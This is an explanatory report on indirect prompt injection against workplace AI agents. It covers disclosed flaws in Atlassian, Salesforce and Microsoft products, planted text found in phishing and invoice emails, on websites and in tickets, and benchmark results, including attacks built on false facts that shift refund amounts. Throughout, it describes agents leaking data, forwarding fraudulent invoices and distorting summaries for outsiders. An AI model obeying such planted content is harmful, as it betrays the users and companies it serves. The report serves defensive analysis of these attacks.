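A support desk has to accept tickets from customers, partners and sometimes anonymous visitors, even if the company asks its staff to be wary of unexpected documents. The employees who process these tickets have far greater access than the people who submit them. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol*, published on 19 June 2025 by Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger of Cato Networks, demonstrated an attack that can occur when those employees use an AI tool to help them.

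The demonstration used Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for support desks, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, Anthropic introduced the standard in November 2024 and Atlassian launched an MCP server in May 2025. An outsider submitted a ticket with planted instructions. A support engineer later used an AI tool to process the ticket, and the tool carried out the instructions with the engineer's permissions. It retrieved internal data that the outsider had no right to see and wrote the data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

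The tool was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Waizel and colleagues stress that the weakness is a pattern that could affect any company that feeds outside submissions to an AI tool with internal access. Perhaps for that reason, neither their account nor Infosecurity Magazine's mentions a response from Atlassian, a fix, or a real attack. Even if Atlassian has made changes, the purpose of the integration is to let the agent read tickets and reply to them.

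Waizel and colleagues also describe a scenario that they did not demonstrate. A criminal takes over the email account of a business partner who has legitimate access to the support desk, and uses it to submit a request. Some time later, a manager answers the request with the help of an AI tool, which spreads a harmful link through the company's internal records. The request would come from the partner's real account, so a rule that trusted known partners would let it through. At Norfund, criminals similarly sent false messages through a correspondence they had taken over.

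Salesforce's customers faced a similar problem with forms. Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work with customer records. Many companies also use its Web-to-Lead feature, which puts a form on a public website and saves visitors' entries as potential sales contacts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma Security discovered a flaw in this arrangement, with a severity score of 9.4, and reported it on 28 July 2025 under the name ForcedLeak.

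Anyone could fill in the form, and the text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked an agent about that contact. The agent could then follow the planted instructions and send customer data to an outside server. According to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025), this was possible partly because Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses still contained an expired one, which an attacker could have bought. Salesforce took back control of the address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of the software, that new patches prevented agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. It is not established whether anyone exploited the flaw.

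In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* reported two more flaws involving the same kind of form, both of which the vendors had fixed. In Salesforce's Agentforce, text that an unknown visitor typed into a public contact form could make an agent send customer records by email. Capsule Security found the Microsoft flaw, CVE-2026-21520, in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. A form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, could make a connected agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. This flaw had a severity score of 7.5.

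### SearchLeak and other attacks that needed a click

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that opened Copilot's company search with a request already filled in. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot carried out the request and sent the results to the attacker. Copilot could search everything the employee could open, including emails, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that this included one-time login codes, which often remain valid for several minutes.

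Microsoft repaired SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) on its own servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use. It rated the flaw critical, but the severity score was only 6.5 because the victim had to click. Varonis had earlier found a similar flaw, Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft repaired it in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the technique still worked in the business version, which was supposed to have additional protection.

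Varonis also found an attack of this type on Rovo and named it RovoBlast. One click on a link could make Rovo collect data from Jira or Confluence and send it to an outside server. In the demonstration, Rovo sent a private API key. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July 2026 and the researcher confirmed the fix, so The Hacker News treats this case as closed. It is unclear whether the fix also affected the flaw PromptArmor reported in May.

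In these three cases the attacker's text reached the assistant as though the employee had typed it, rather than through an email, document or ticket that the agent read during a task, so it falls outside the definition of indirect prompt injection. An assistant trained to ignore every instruction in retrieved documents would still have followed the link's instruction, because it appeared where the user's own request normally goes. But the employee has a chance to notice a suspicious link and not click it, which the recipient of an EchoLeak email did not have.

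### What the repairs changed

Willison's *ForcedLeak* (2025) calls the Salesforce flaw a classic case of his three conditions, and his *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about Atlassian's tickets. The other flaws also meet the conditions, if a link that supplies the user's request counts as untrusted content. In every case, the agent's owner intended it to have access to private data, and its work required it to read text from outsiders.

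Most of the repairs that vendors have described limit the routes by which agents can send data out. Salesforce restricted the web addresses to which agents could send output, and OpenAI closed the particular route that Bargury and Sharbat had used. Vendors favor this approach because ordinary software can check a web address against a list of approved ones, and customers hardly notice the restriction. Taking away access to company files, or refusing to read customers' messages, would remove the reason for buying the product.

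Leaks are hard to block because a workplace agent can send data out in many ways. Salesforce's 2025 patch dealt with untrusted web addresses, but the 2026 Agentforce attack sent customer data out by email. Atlassian's web search setting did not stop another tool from contacting outside servers. In the ticket demonstration, the data left in a reply to the customer, which a company can't block because its support desk depends on such replies. Restricting agents to approved destinations can also fail. An address on Salesforce's approved list had expired, and both EchoLeak and SearchLeak passed data to the attacker through Microsoft services.

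The repairs were still useful, because each one closed a route that worked and an attacker then had to find another. But when a vendor announces a fix, it usually means that one combination of input and exit no longer works. The model may still be unable to tell a customer's question from an attacker's instruction, and ReLeak is the clearest sign that this weakness remained.

### How much the demonstrations prove

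Vendor advisories confirm that the EchoLeak and SearchLeak flaws existed, but none of these reports gives a success rate. Researchers who want to show that a flaw exists can adjust an attack until it works, and they have little reason to count the failures. A criminal who sent the same email to a thousand companies might succeed at all of them or almost none, depending on the model, each company's settings and what employees asked.

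The sample is also not random. Researchers usually wait for a repair before they publish, so the record consists mostly of flaws that somebody found, reported and persuaded a vendor to fix. PromptArmor published Rovo's document flaw unrepaired only because it gave up waiting for a fix. The record omits flaws that vendors repaired quietly and flaws that criminals found and kept to themselves. Microsoft's Copilot appears in more of these cases than any other product, but this may be because it is widely used and attracts more researchers, so the count doesn't show that its competitors are safer.

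Nearly all the researchers who found these flaws sell security products or services, and some of their reports double as advertising. Waizel and colleagues, for example, recommend rules that customers can set up in Cato's own software. The findings are still worth considering, particularly where a vendor has issued a fix, but this commercial interest is a reason for more caution about general claims of how exposed companies are. The same caution applies to the ticket demonstration and Rovo's document flaw, for which the only technical evidence comes from the researchers who reported them.

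Second-hand reports can make the record look worse than it is. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the April 2026 flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce "were exploited in practice" and classifies them as actual harm. But the entry's text is AI-generated, and Security Boulevard describes the same events as a research finding about what attackers could have done. An incident count based on such a database would include demonstrations as well as real thefts. In a smaller error, The Next Web places EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak within six months, but the first and last disclosures were a year apart.

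The absence of known victims is equally hard to interpret. Microsoft and several of the researchers who found the flaws say they know of no real attacks. The Hacker News notes that the lack of evidence in two reports on Rovo does not rule out an attack. In some of these demonstrations, the victim would have seen nothing unusual, and the request that carried the data away could look like normal traffic to a trusted service. A vendor with detailed logs might be able to rule out exploitation, but none of these accounts describes a search of such logs.

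These researchers measured success by whether confidential data reached an outside server. None of them reported trying to change the amount or account number on an invoice while the agent was processing it, which is the largest gap for a company that lets an agent prepare payments. The same products might be more or less vulnerable to that kind of task tampering, since the planted text would have to pass as a fact about the transaction but would not need to make the agent send anything unusual.

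## Attempts seen in real email, on websites and in ticket queues

Security companies also find planted content that strangers have sent to real inboxes or put on public websites. This shows that someone attempted an attack, but not that an agent obeyed, and an agent can obey without anyone losing money.

### The invoice fraud of October 2026

Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud written for both people and AI agents on 22 October 2026. It published its findings on 26 October, according to the list of posts in its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails, which contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the target company, usually wrote to its financial controller,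 and mentioned a 10% discount that would soon expire. A fabricated reply chain made the request look like part of an ongoing conversation.

Everything the controller could see was ordinary business email compromise. In September, Microsoft (2026) had described a similar fraud aimed only at people, in which criminals sent more than a million emails containing a fake email thread between a chief executive and ServiceNow.

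The October emails also contained hidden instructions for any AI agent that read the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF invoice to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. The agent didn't need permission to make payments. Trent points out that forwarding alone could put the invoice into an automated queue, or in front of an employee who expects to receive invoices. After the product demonstrations, vendors' main fix was to restrict where an agent can send data, which would probably not help here because the email would stay inside the company.

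Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent mentions no model that did what the attacker wanted. But these results cover only what the models wrote about the emails, so they don't show what an agent with permission to forward mail would have done.

Trent reports no cases of an agent forwarding the invoice or a company paying it. Even if a company had paid, it would be hard to tell whether its agent had contributed, because the visible part of the email could have deceived the controller on its own.

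Trent expects the method to spread because criminals copy techniques that have proved effective. It could spread, but nothing published about this campaign shows that the hidden text worked. A criminal who already sends false invoices can add a hidden sentence with almost no extra effort, so it would be worth trying even if it hardly ever worked.

### Barracuda's emails for two readers

Barracuda published similar findings on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Barracuda's main example, an email that looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment and its password. Opening the file would lead to stolen login details or malware. Hidden text was meant to make an AI assistant describe the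 email as legitimate or urgent, in case the recipient had overlooked it.

An assistant that can only write summaries could still cause harm. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes an employee who ignores a suspicious email, then asks for a summary of the inbox and finds the same email presented as an urgent recommendation from a trusted tool. This gives the criminal a second chance to persuade the employee, now with the assistant's apparent support.

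In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false priority action, changing a supplier's payment details, to its summary. An employee who followed the summary could send money to the criminal. Of these emails, this one comes closest to the task tampering that the product researchers did not test. A check for stray commands might catch it because it is still a command to the assistant, but an email that simply stated the wrong account number would be harder to catch.

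For such an email to cause a loss, the hidden text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, and the employee has to believe the summary and make the payment without checking. Arntz says that whether the text reaches the model depends on how the particular tool extracts and prepares the email. Barracuda's examples show only that somebody wrote the text. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the main campaign was.

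Some people plant such text for reasons other than stealing money. Barracuda also described a CV with hidden text instructing an AI screening tool to give the applicant 10 out of 10. This would count as indirect prompt injection, just as the false invoice would, so any total that combines the two is a poor measure of the risk to payments.

These attempts began before October. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported in July 2025 that the company's analysts had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails.

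### Most of the early attempts targeted spam filters

Criminals have also tried to influence the AI filters that many companies use to screen incoming email. On 25 June 2026, two Sublime employees reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) that almost all the prompt injection their company was seeing in real email was intended to make AI security tools classify harmful emails as safe. This suggests that attacks on assistants were rare in Sublime's customers' mail in the first half of the year, but the report came four months before the invoice campaign and can't show how common such attacks have become since.

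The two kinds are easy to confuse. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from September 2025, found by the security company StrongestLayer, with a supposed invoice from Booking.com. Its hidden text included irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably to confuse language-detection software, and an instruction to classify the email as harmless. Like the October 2026 emails, it combined an invoice with hidden text for an AI system. But the hidden text was only meant to get the email into a person's inbox, and the fraud still depended on that person.

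Sublime calls prompt injection "direct" when an email tries to make an agent act and "indirect" when it tries to mislead a filter. Both are indirect under Greshake and colleagues' definition, because the attacker plants text that an AI system reads later. A reader who takes Sublime's "indirect" attacks to be attacks on office assistants would greatly overestimate how many assistants criminals had targeted.

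It is unclear how well the attempts on filters work. In May 2026, Sublime Security described phishing emails in which attackers had hidden text from a newsletter that earlier filters had accepted. Sublime thought this could change a verdict from suspicious to harmless if the other warning signs were weak. They were strong in its example, where the email impersonated a brand, contained suspicious links and came from a first-time sender. Luke Wescott, a Sublime engineer, told IT Brew that the attackers were "poking the bear a little bit" to see what they could get away with. Sublime can't tell from its own records how often the attempts succeed, because it could easily have missed emails that deceived its filter.

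Hidden text is also poor evidence of prompt injection, because much of it contains no instructions. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda detected more than a million phishing emails that used large amounts of harmless hidden text to confuse filters. Spammers used this method long before companies had AI assistants. When Microsoft (2026) searched email for concealed instructions to AI systems, it found phishing that used the same kind of concealment to keep suspicious words from filters. Neither finding measures how many criminals tried to control an agent.

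Some emails more closely resemble the attacks researchers have demonstrated. Scholten and Filar describe a phishing campaign, sent partly from compromised business accounts, that used a fake shared document to steal passwords. Its hidden text imitated the background information an AI assistant receives from its own software, and part of it was written as if the model itself were speaking. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest why someone might try this, since the models they tested tended to infer a passage's role from how it sounded. Sublime's system still classified the emails as malicious, partly because the sender had no previous connection with the recipient's company. It would not have had that warning sign if the emails had come from a real supplier's hijacked account, and criminals have taken over a legitimate account before, in the case of a Norfund employee.

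### Websites

Text planted on a public website can affect any agent that visits the page, whereas a planted email has to reach a particular mailbox. An agent might visit the page during a task, for example to look up a supplier or read a product's documentation.

Google reported in April 2026 that a scan of the web had found a 32% rise in malicious detections between November 2025 and February 2026. The attempts showed little sophistication. The increase is a reason to keep watching, but a company can't judge from a percentage alone how likely its agent is to meet such a page, because a rise from 100 pages to 132 and a rise from 100,000 to 132,000 are both 32%. The low sophistication is also hard to interpret, because a scan finds crude attempts more easily than subtle ones, such as a page that gives a false bank account in an ordinary sentence.

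According to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026 that some websites contained hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This is a more serious aim than persuading an assistant to praise an email. But it only threatens agents that can make such payments, and the existence of the pages doesn't show that any such agent visited them and paid.

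*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that two active campaigns caused agents to make unauthorised payments and led to financial losses. If true, this would be important evidence because it would connect planted content to an agent's actions and a resulting loss. But the summary is AI-generated, and the same database had wrongly recorded the Copilot Studio and Agentforce flaws as real attacks. The entry is a reason to look for a victim's account or a record of the payments, and the losses remain unconfirmed until one appears.

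### Support tickets

The phishing campaign that Scholten and Filar describe also used a support ticket. Below the hidden text, the criminals had pasted a real conversation, unrelated to the recipient, that began as a ticket in Zendesk, a customer service system. Scholten and Filar say that criminals often add such threads to make a security scanner treat an email as legitimate business correspondence.

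The email quoted a genuine conversation, but the people in that conversation had no connection with the email. For a company that lets an agent handle tickets, this means that a genuine conversation in a ticket history doesn't prove that its participants were involved in the message quoting it.

In one of Barracuda's examples, someone sent a support bot a false maintenance request to try to make it reveal its configuration, the settings and instructions that determine how it works. Mascellino doesn't report whether the bot complied. The aim was more modest than in Waizel and colleagues' ticket demonstration.

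### Confirmed losses, and who is looking for them

None of these email reports traces a payment or data theft to an assistant that obeyed planted content. For websites, the only claim of losses is in the OECD entry. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) said in May that prompt injection had had only a handful of attested victims, far fewer than the number of business email compromise complaints the FBI receives each year.

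These findings can't rule out losses elsewhere, particularly in software development. One incident, in February 2026, involved the AI workflow that sorted incoming issues for the coding tool Cline. Developers' issues resemble support tickets because outsiders often write them and the agent reading them may have access that the outsiders lack.

Sublime, Barracuda, StrongestLayer and Darktrace all sell protection against malicious email, so they benefit when customers worry about new attacks. There is no sign that they invented these emails, and Sublime reported that most injections targeted filters, a less alarming finding than it could have presented. Their commercial interest has more influence on what they choose to publish, since one unusual email makes a better article than a month in which nobody attacked an assistant. Sublime listed three posts about hidden text or prompt injection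 between 14 and 26 October 2026, one of them company news. These posts show that the subject had become important to Sublime, but not how many customers received such emails.

Each company also sees only part of the problem. An email security company examines its own customers' mail, and if it blocks a message before an assistant reads it, nobody learns whether the assistant would have obeyed. A scan of public websites doesn't cover private mailboxes, shared documents or internal tickets, where a company's agent does much of its work. Combining the two kinds of report would still leave out most of that material.

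Successful attacks may be the hardest to find. If an assistant recommends a fraudulent change of bank details and an employee approves it, the company's records may show only the employee's approval, so the company would probably report it as ordinary invoice fraud. Some victims also keep the details private, as Orion did. The small number of known victims is therefore weak evidence that attacks fail, although it counts against claims that they are already causing large losses.

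According to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, these attacks can do more harm as companies give AI agents greater access to confidential information and business applications. A company that finds planted content in its email therefore needs to know whether an agent acted on it. An investigator would need the original email, the text the agent received, and a record of the agent's tool calls. If the agent only wrote a summary, the investigator would also need that summary, because a payment made by an employee who had read it would look like the employee's own decision.

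## Experiments on whether agents obey planted commands or believe false facts

Attacks found in real email rarely show how an agent responded, so researchers set up a simulated office, give an agent a job in it and plant the content themselves. Most of these experiments plant a command, such as an order to send money to a stranger. A smaller number plant a false claim about the job, such as a wrong refund amount, and test whether the agent acts on it. An agent that has learned to ignore planted commands may still believe a false claim, so a company that lets an agent handle money needs to know how it responds to both.

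### How a benchmark works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a shared set of test tasks with automatic scoring that lets researchers compare models under the same conditions. Several later studies use it, including Lilienthal and Hong's search for documents that could change mid-task. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and file storage, as well as a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Small programs stand in for the real applications, so when the agent calls the tool for sending an email, the program records a message in a simulated outbox and nothing leaves the researchers' computer.

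Each test case combines a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. At the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The researchers put the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in an email or a file. They know which tool calls each user task requires, so they can choose a place the agent has to read.

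The collection pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The bank setting has 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The four settings together have 97 user tasks and 629 cases. The collection has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both inspect the state of the simulated office, such as whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code instead of a language model as the judge because planted text that misled the agent might also mislead a model judging it.

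Researchers have to read the two scores together, because an agent that refused to open any email would never obey a planted command but would also be useless. A low attack success rate can also be a sign of incompetence. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models were generally easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the model can't do it then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it is secure.

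The 2024 models completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks when no attack was present. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for planted commands. Most models' completion rates on user tasks also fell by 10 to 25 percentage points when an attack was present. An attack can therefore disrupt a company's work even if the agent never does what the attacker wanted.

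### The US government's hijacking test

A benchmark score depends on the quality of the benchmark's attacks, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) demonstrated in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the simulated office tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had set aside for testing. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which they were not designed for.

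The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% figure reflected the age of the attacks as much as the strength of the model. Testing with a fixed set of attacks understates the risk from a persistent attacker, who can learn from each failure and try again.

CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each, because a language model may respond differently to identical input. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. CAISI found that the five goals differed greatly in how often they succeeded and how much harm they would do, but an average counts them equally. One goal was to send a harmless email to an unknown recipient, and another was to steal and delete a user's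 files.

These results are historical. The model dates from October 2024, and AI companies have since trained their models against attacks of this kind.

### Results for the leading models of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a test in which another AI model, GPT-Red, generates indirect prompt injections. Astra resisted 99.79% of them, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

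GPT-Red was also used in Astra's training, which is a reason to give more weight to a test from outside OpenAI. The security company Gray Swan builds a benchmark from its public contests, in which people attack AI agents. OpenAI's version contained 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tool use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

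Anthropic also tested prompt injection for the system card of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the main figures. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5, and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 worked in a web browser. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the external benchmark.

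The two companies may have used different selections of attacks and different safeguards, so we can't conclude from their results that Opus 5 is about four times as secure as Astra. Comparisons within one company's card are more reliable, and these show a large improvement in a short time. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6, when it worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

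The 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol is the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's own test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that this is not the probability that a company will suffer an attack, and the same is true of the other percentages here. A company's risk also depends on how many attacks its agent receives, so one that receives thousands might see several succeed even at 0.21%.

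The contests are also a reason to be cautious about very low success rates. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, though attacks succeeded far more often on some models than on others. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less common. A company therefore can't assume that its agent is safe from an attack developed against another company's model.

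Another OpenAI test more closely resembles an agent encountering a planted command during ordinary work. The agent has a browsing task but no internet connection, and it can find a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra interacted with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is far higher than one would expect in normal use, but the difference between the models is still impressive.

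These results justify some optimism about planted commands. But in all the experiments, the attacker wants something the user didn't ask for, such as stolen data or a payment to a stranger. A model can learn to recognise that kind of departure from its task. A buyer who wants a larger refund doesn't need to divert the agent from its task, because the agent is already working out the refund.

### A refund of $899.99 or $1,074.99

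The Amazon study *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which every attack tampers with the task in progress. The study counts planted content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not it contains a command.

In their main example, an agent works for an online marketplace and has to resolve a dispute about a damaged item. The user tells it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The agent also has to read the buyer's evidence, which supports a refund of $1,074.99. The extra $175 is supposedly the cost of a repair.

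The correct and harmful actions differ only in the amount refunded. In both, the agent reads the evidence, calls the refund tool and pays the buyer, so a check for unexpected tools or unknown recipients would not catch the harmful one. The agent can still work out the correct amount without outside help, because the user has named the record that decides it and the agent can open that record.

The buyer can justify the larger refund in several ways. Zhang and colleagues derived six of them from the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made without seeing the true state of the world. In this model, a decision-maker chooses an action based on its beliefs about which outcome to pursue, how to choose, which actions are available, what those actions do, what its observations mean and what the current state is. Changing any one of these beliefs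 can change the action. The researchers use the list to write attacks that lead to the same harmful result for different reasons. They don't assume that a language model stores the six beliefs separately.

| Belief that the planted text targets | False or unauthorised claim in the refund case | Mean success without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: what outcome to pursue | A plain demand for $1,074.99 | 15.0% |
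| Decision rule: how to choose | A policy that supposedly adds the repair cost to refunds | 21.2% |
| Consequences: what an action will cause | A smaller refund would make the buyer reverse the card payment | 13.7% |
| Available actions: what the agent can do | The system can't process a smaller amount | 19.0% |
| Observation: what a recorded value means | The $899.99 on record leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% |
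| State: what is currently true | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% |

Only the plain demand resembles the commands in earlier benchmarks. The other five give the agent false information. A claim about the current state is perhaps the hardest to distinguish from honest evidence, since agents read such claims as part of resolving a dispute.

### How the researchers built the 90 cases

The benchmark has 28 cases in a company office, 31 in software project management and 31 in the marketplace. Each attacker has a legitimate role in the setting. Office attackers are vendors, partners or clients who share a workspace with the company, software project attackers are outside contributors, and marketplace attackers are buyers or sellers. They can write only where someone in that role normally could. They know which kinds of decision their text might affect, but not what the user will ask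 the agent to do.

A language model drafted the cases under written rules, and the researchers revised them. Two people then separately reviewed 111 designs, checking whether the attacker could realistically have written the planted content, whether the agent could find the correct answer, and whether believing the content would cause a defined harm. They agreed least often, 84.7% of the time, on whether the agent could find the correct answer. This is understandable, because it is often debatable who gets to decide something in a business. After corrections, 90 cases remained.

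For each case, the researchers wrote up to three attacks on each belief, then removed those that couldn't justify the harmful result on their own or that targeted the wrong belief. This left 1,343 single-reason attacks. Each case also has one attack that combines several reasons, so every model was tested in 1,433 runs with an attack and 90 with nothing planted.

Code checked the amounts, recipients and other exact values. When the harm was in text the agent wrote, such as a misleading email, a language model answered one yes-or-no question about that text. Human reviewers agreed with 173 of a sample of 178 automatic judgements. As in AgentDojo, the task and the attack have separate scores, so one run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack.

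### What the agents believed

With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average. The rate was 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 17.4% for Kimi K2.5, 12.9% for GLM-5 and 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents completed 95.3% of the tasks without an attack and 83.7% under attack.

False rules succeeded most often, at 21.2%, followed by false claims about the available actions at 19.0% and about the current state at 18.6%. Plain objectives succeeded 15.0% of the time, and false claims about consequences and observations succeeded slightly less often than that. Whether false claims worked better than plain objectives therefore depended on what the claims were about.

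Of the differences in the expected direction, only the one for false rules is clearly more than chance. The researchers estimated the margin of error by resampling the 90 cases 10,000 times. False rules had an advantage of 6.2 percentage points over plain objectives, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 10.4. False states had an advantage of 3.6 points, but the interval ran from -3.4 to 10.9.

The six averages also come from partly different sets of tasks, because some beliefs don't suit every case. In the 37 cases where all six beliefs were possible, false states succeeded 21.8% of the time and plain objectives 9.4%, a much larger gap than in the overall averages. But across all cases in the company office, the setting most like the invoice work described earlier, plain objectives succeeded more often (19.2%) than false rules (15.7%) or false states (10.7%). In the nine office cases that allowed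 all six beliefs, false states were again ahead of plain objectives, at 17.0% against 8.1%, but nine cases are too few to settle which works better there.

For payments, it may be more useful to compare cases by where the harm appears. In 52 cases, the attack changes which action the agent takes or an exact value such as an amount, a recipient or a permission. In these cases, false states succeeded 23.3% of the time and plain objectives 9.4%. In the other 38, the harm is in something the agent writes, and false states succeeded less often than plain objectives (12.7% versus 22.9%). One possible explanation is that agents expect to look up an amount in a document, so a false amount seems like ordinary data, while a request for particular wording seems like an ordinary part of drafting an email. The study doesn't test this. If the pattern holds, a company that tested its payment agent only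 with planted commands would learn little about the agent's most likely mistakes.

Results were uneven in another marketplace case, in which a buyer wants to return a $2,799.99 camera and has submitted measurements showing that it falls short of the listing. The platform's policy treats such measurements as objective evidence, so the correct decision is to approve the refund. The seller plants text meant to get it denied. A plain instruction to deny the refund worked on none of the five models, while one false account of the camera's condition worked on three. Across all 12 single-reason attacks in this case, eight of 60 runs ended in a denial. The attack that combined several arguments failed against every model, although combined attacks had the highest average success rate over the 90 cases, at 21.8%.

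### Agents seldom noticed a false fact

Zhang and colleagues also examined how GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded after reading planted content. They had Claude Opus 4.6 sort 442 runs from each model by what the agent did and wrote while working. GLM-5 followed the planted content in 12.9% of these runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 12.0%. Sonnet 4.5 openly considered the content and rejected it in 44.3% of runs, compared with 25.1% for GLM-5. In most of the remaining runs, the agent never mentioned the planted content and reached a result that the attacker didn't want.

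When the agents rejected the content, they nearly always cited the source the user had told them to rely on. They identified the text as attempted manipulation much less often, in 43.4% of rejections for Sonnet 4.5 and 18.0% for GLM-5. These rates were highest for plain objectives, at 69.2% and 37.5%, and lowest when the text misstated the current state or the meaning of an observation.

An agent can therefore reject a false refund amount by checking the order record, without detecting the attempted deception. That is enough to handle the refund correctly, but the company would get no warning about the buyer, and if the record had been missing, the agent would have had little reason to doubt the amount. Staff who search an agent's notes for words like "suspicious" would find mostly crude attacks. In the same study, a filter that removes suspicious text had a similar weakness. It cut the success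 rate of plain objectives to 2.4% but left that of false states at 12.1%.

The five models aren't the strongest available in late 2026. Anthropic has released Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 since Sonnet 4.5, and the study includes no models from OpenAI or Google. Newer models might do better, just as Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4. But this can't be confirmed from the system cards, because their published results cover planted instructions, not false facts.

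### Newer models and commands for a nearly correct result

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with near-target attacks, whose commands stay close to the user's task. They started from the correct action and had a language model write incorrect variations of it, each with an instruction requesting that variation. In one banking example, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0 to a particular account. An ordinary benchmark attack tells the agent to change the user's password. The near-target attacks ask for the same payment on the next day, or for 51.0.

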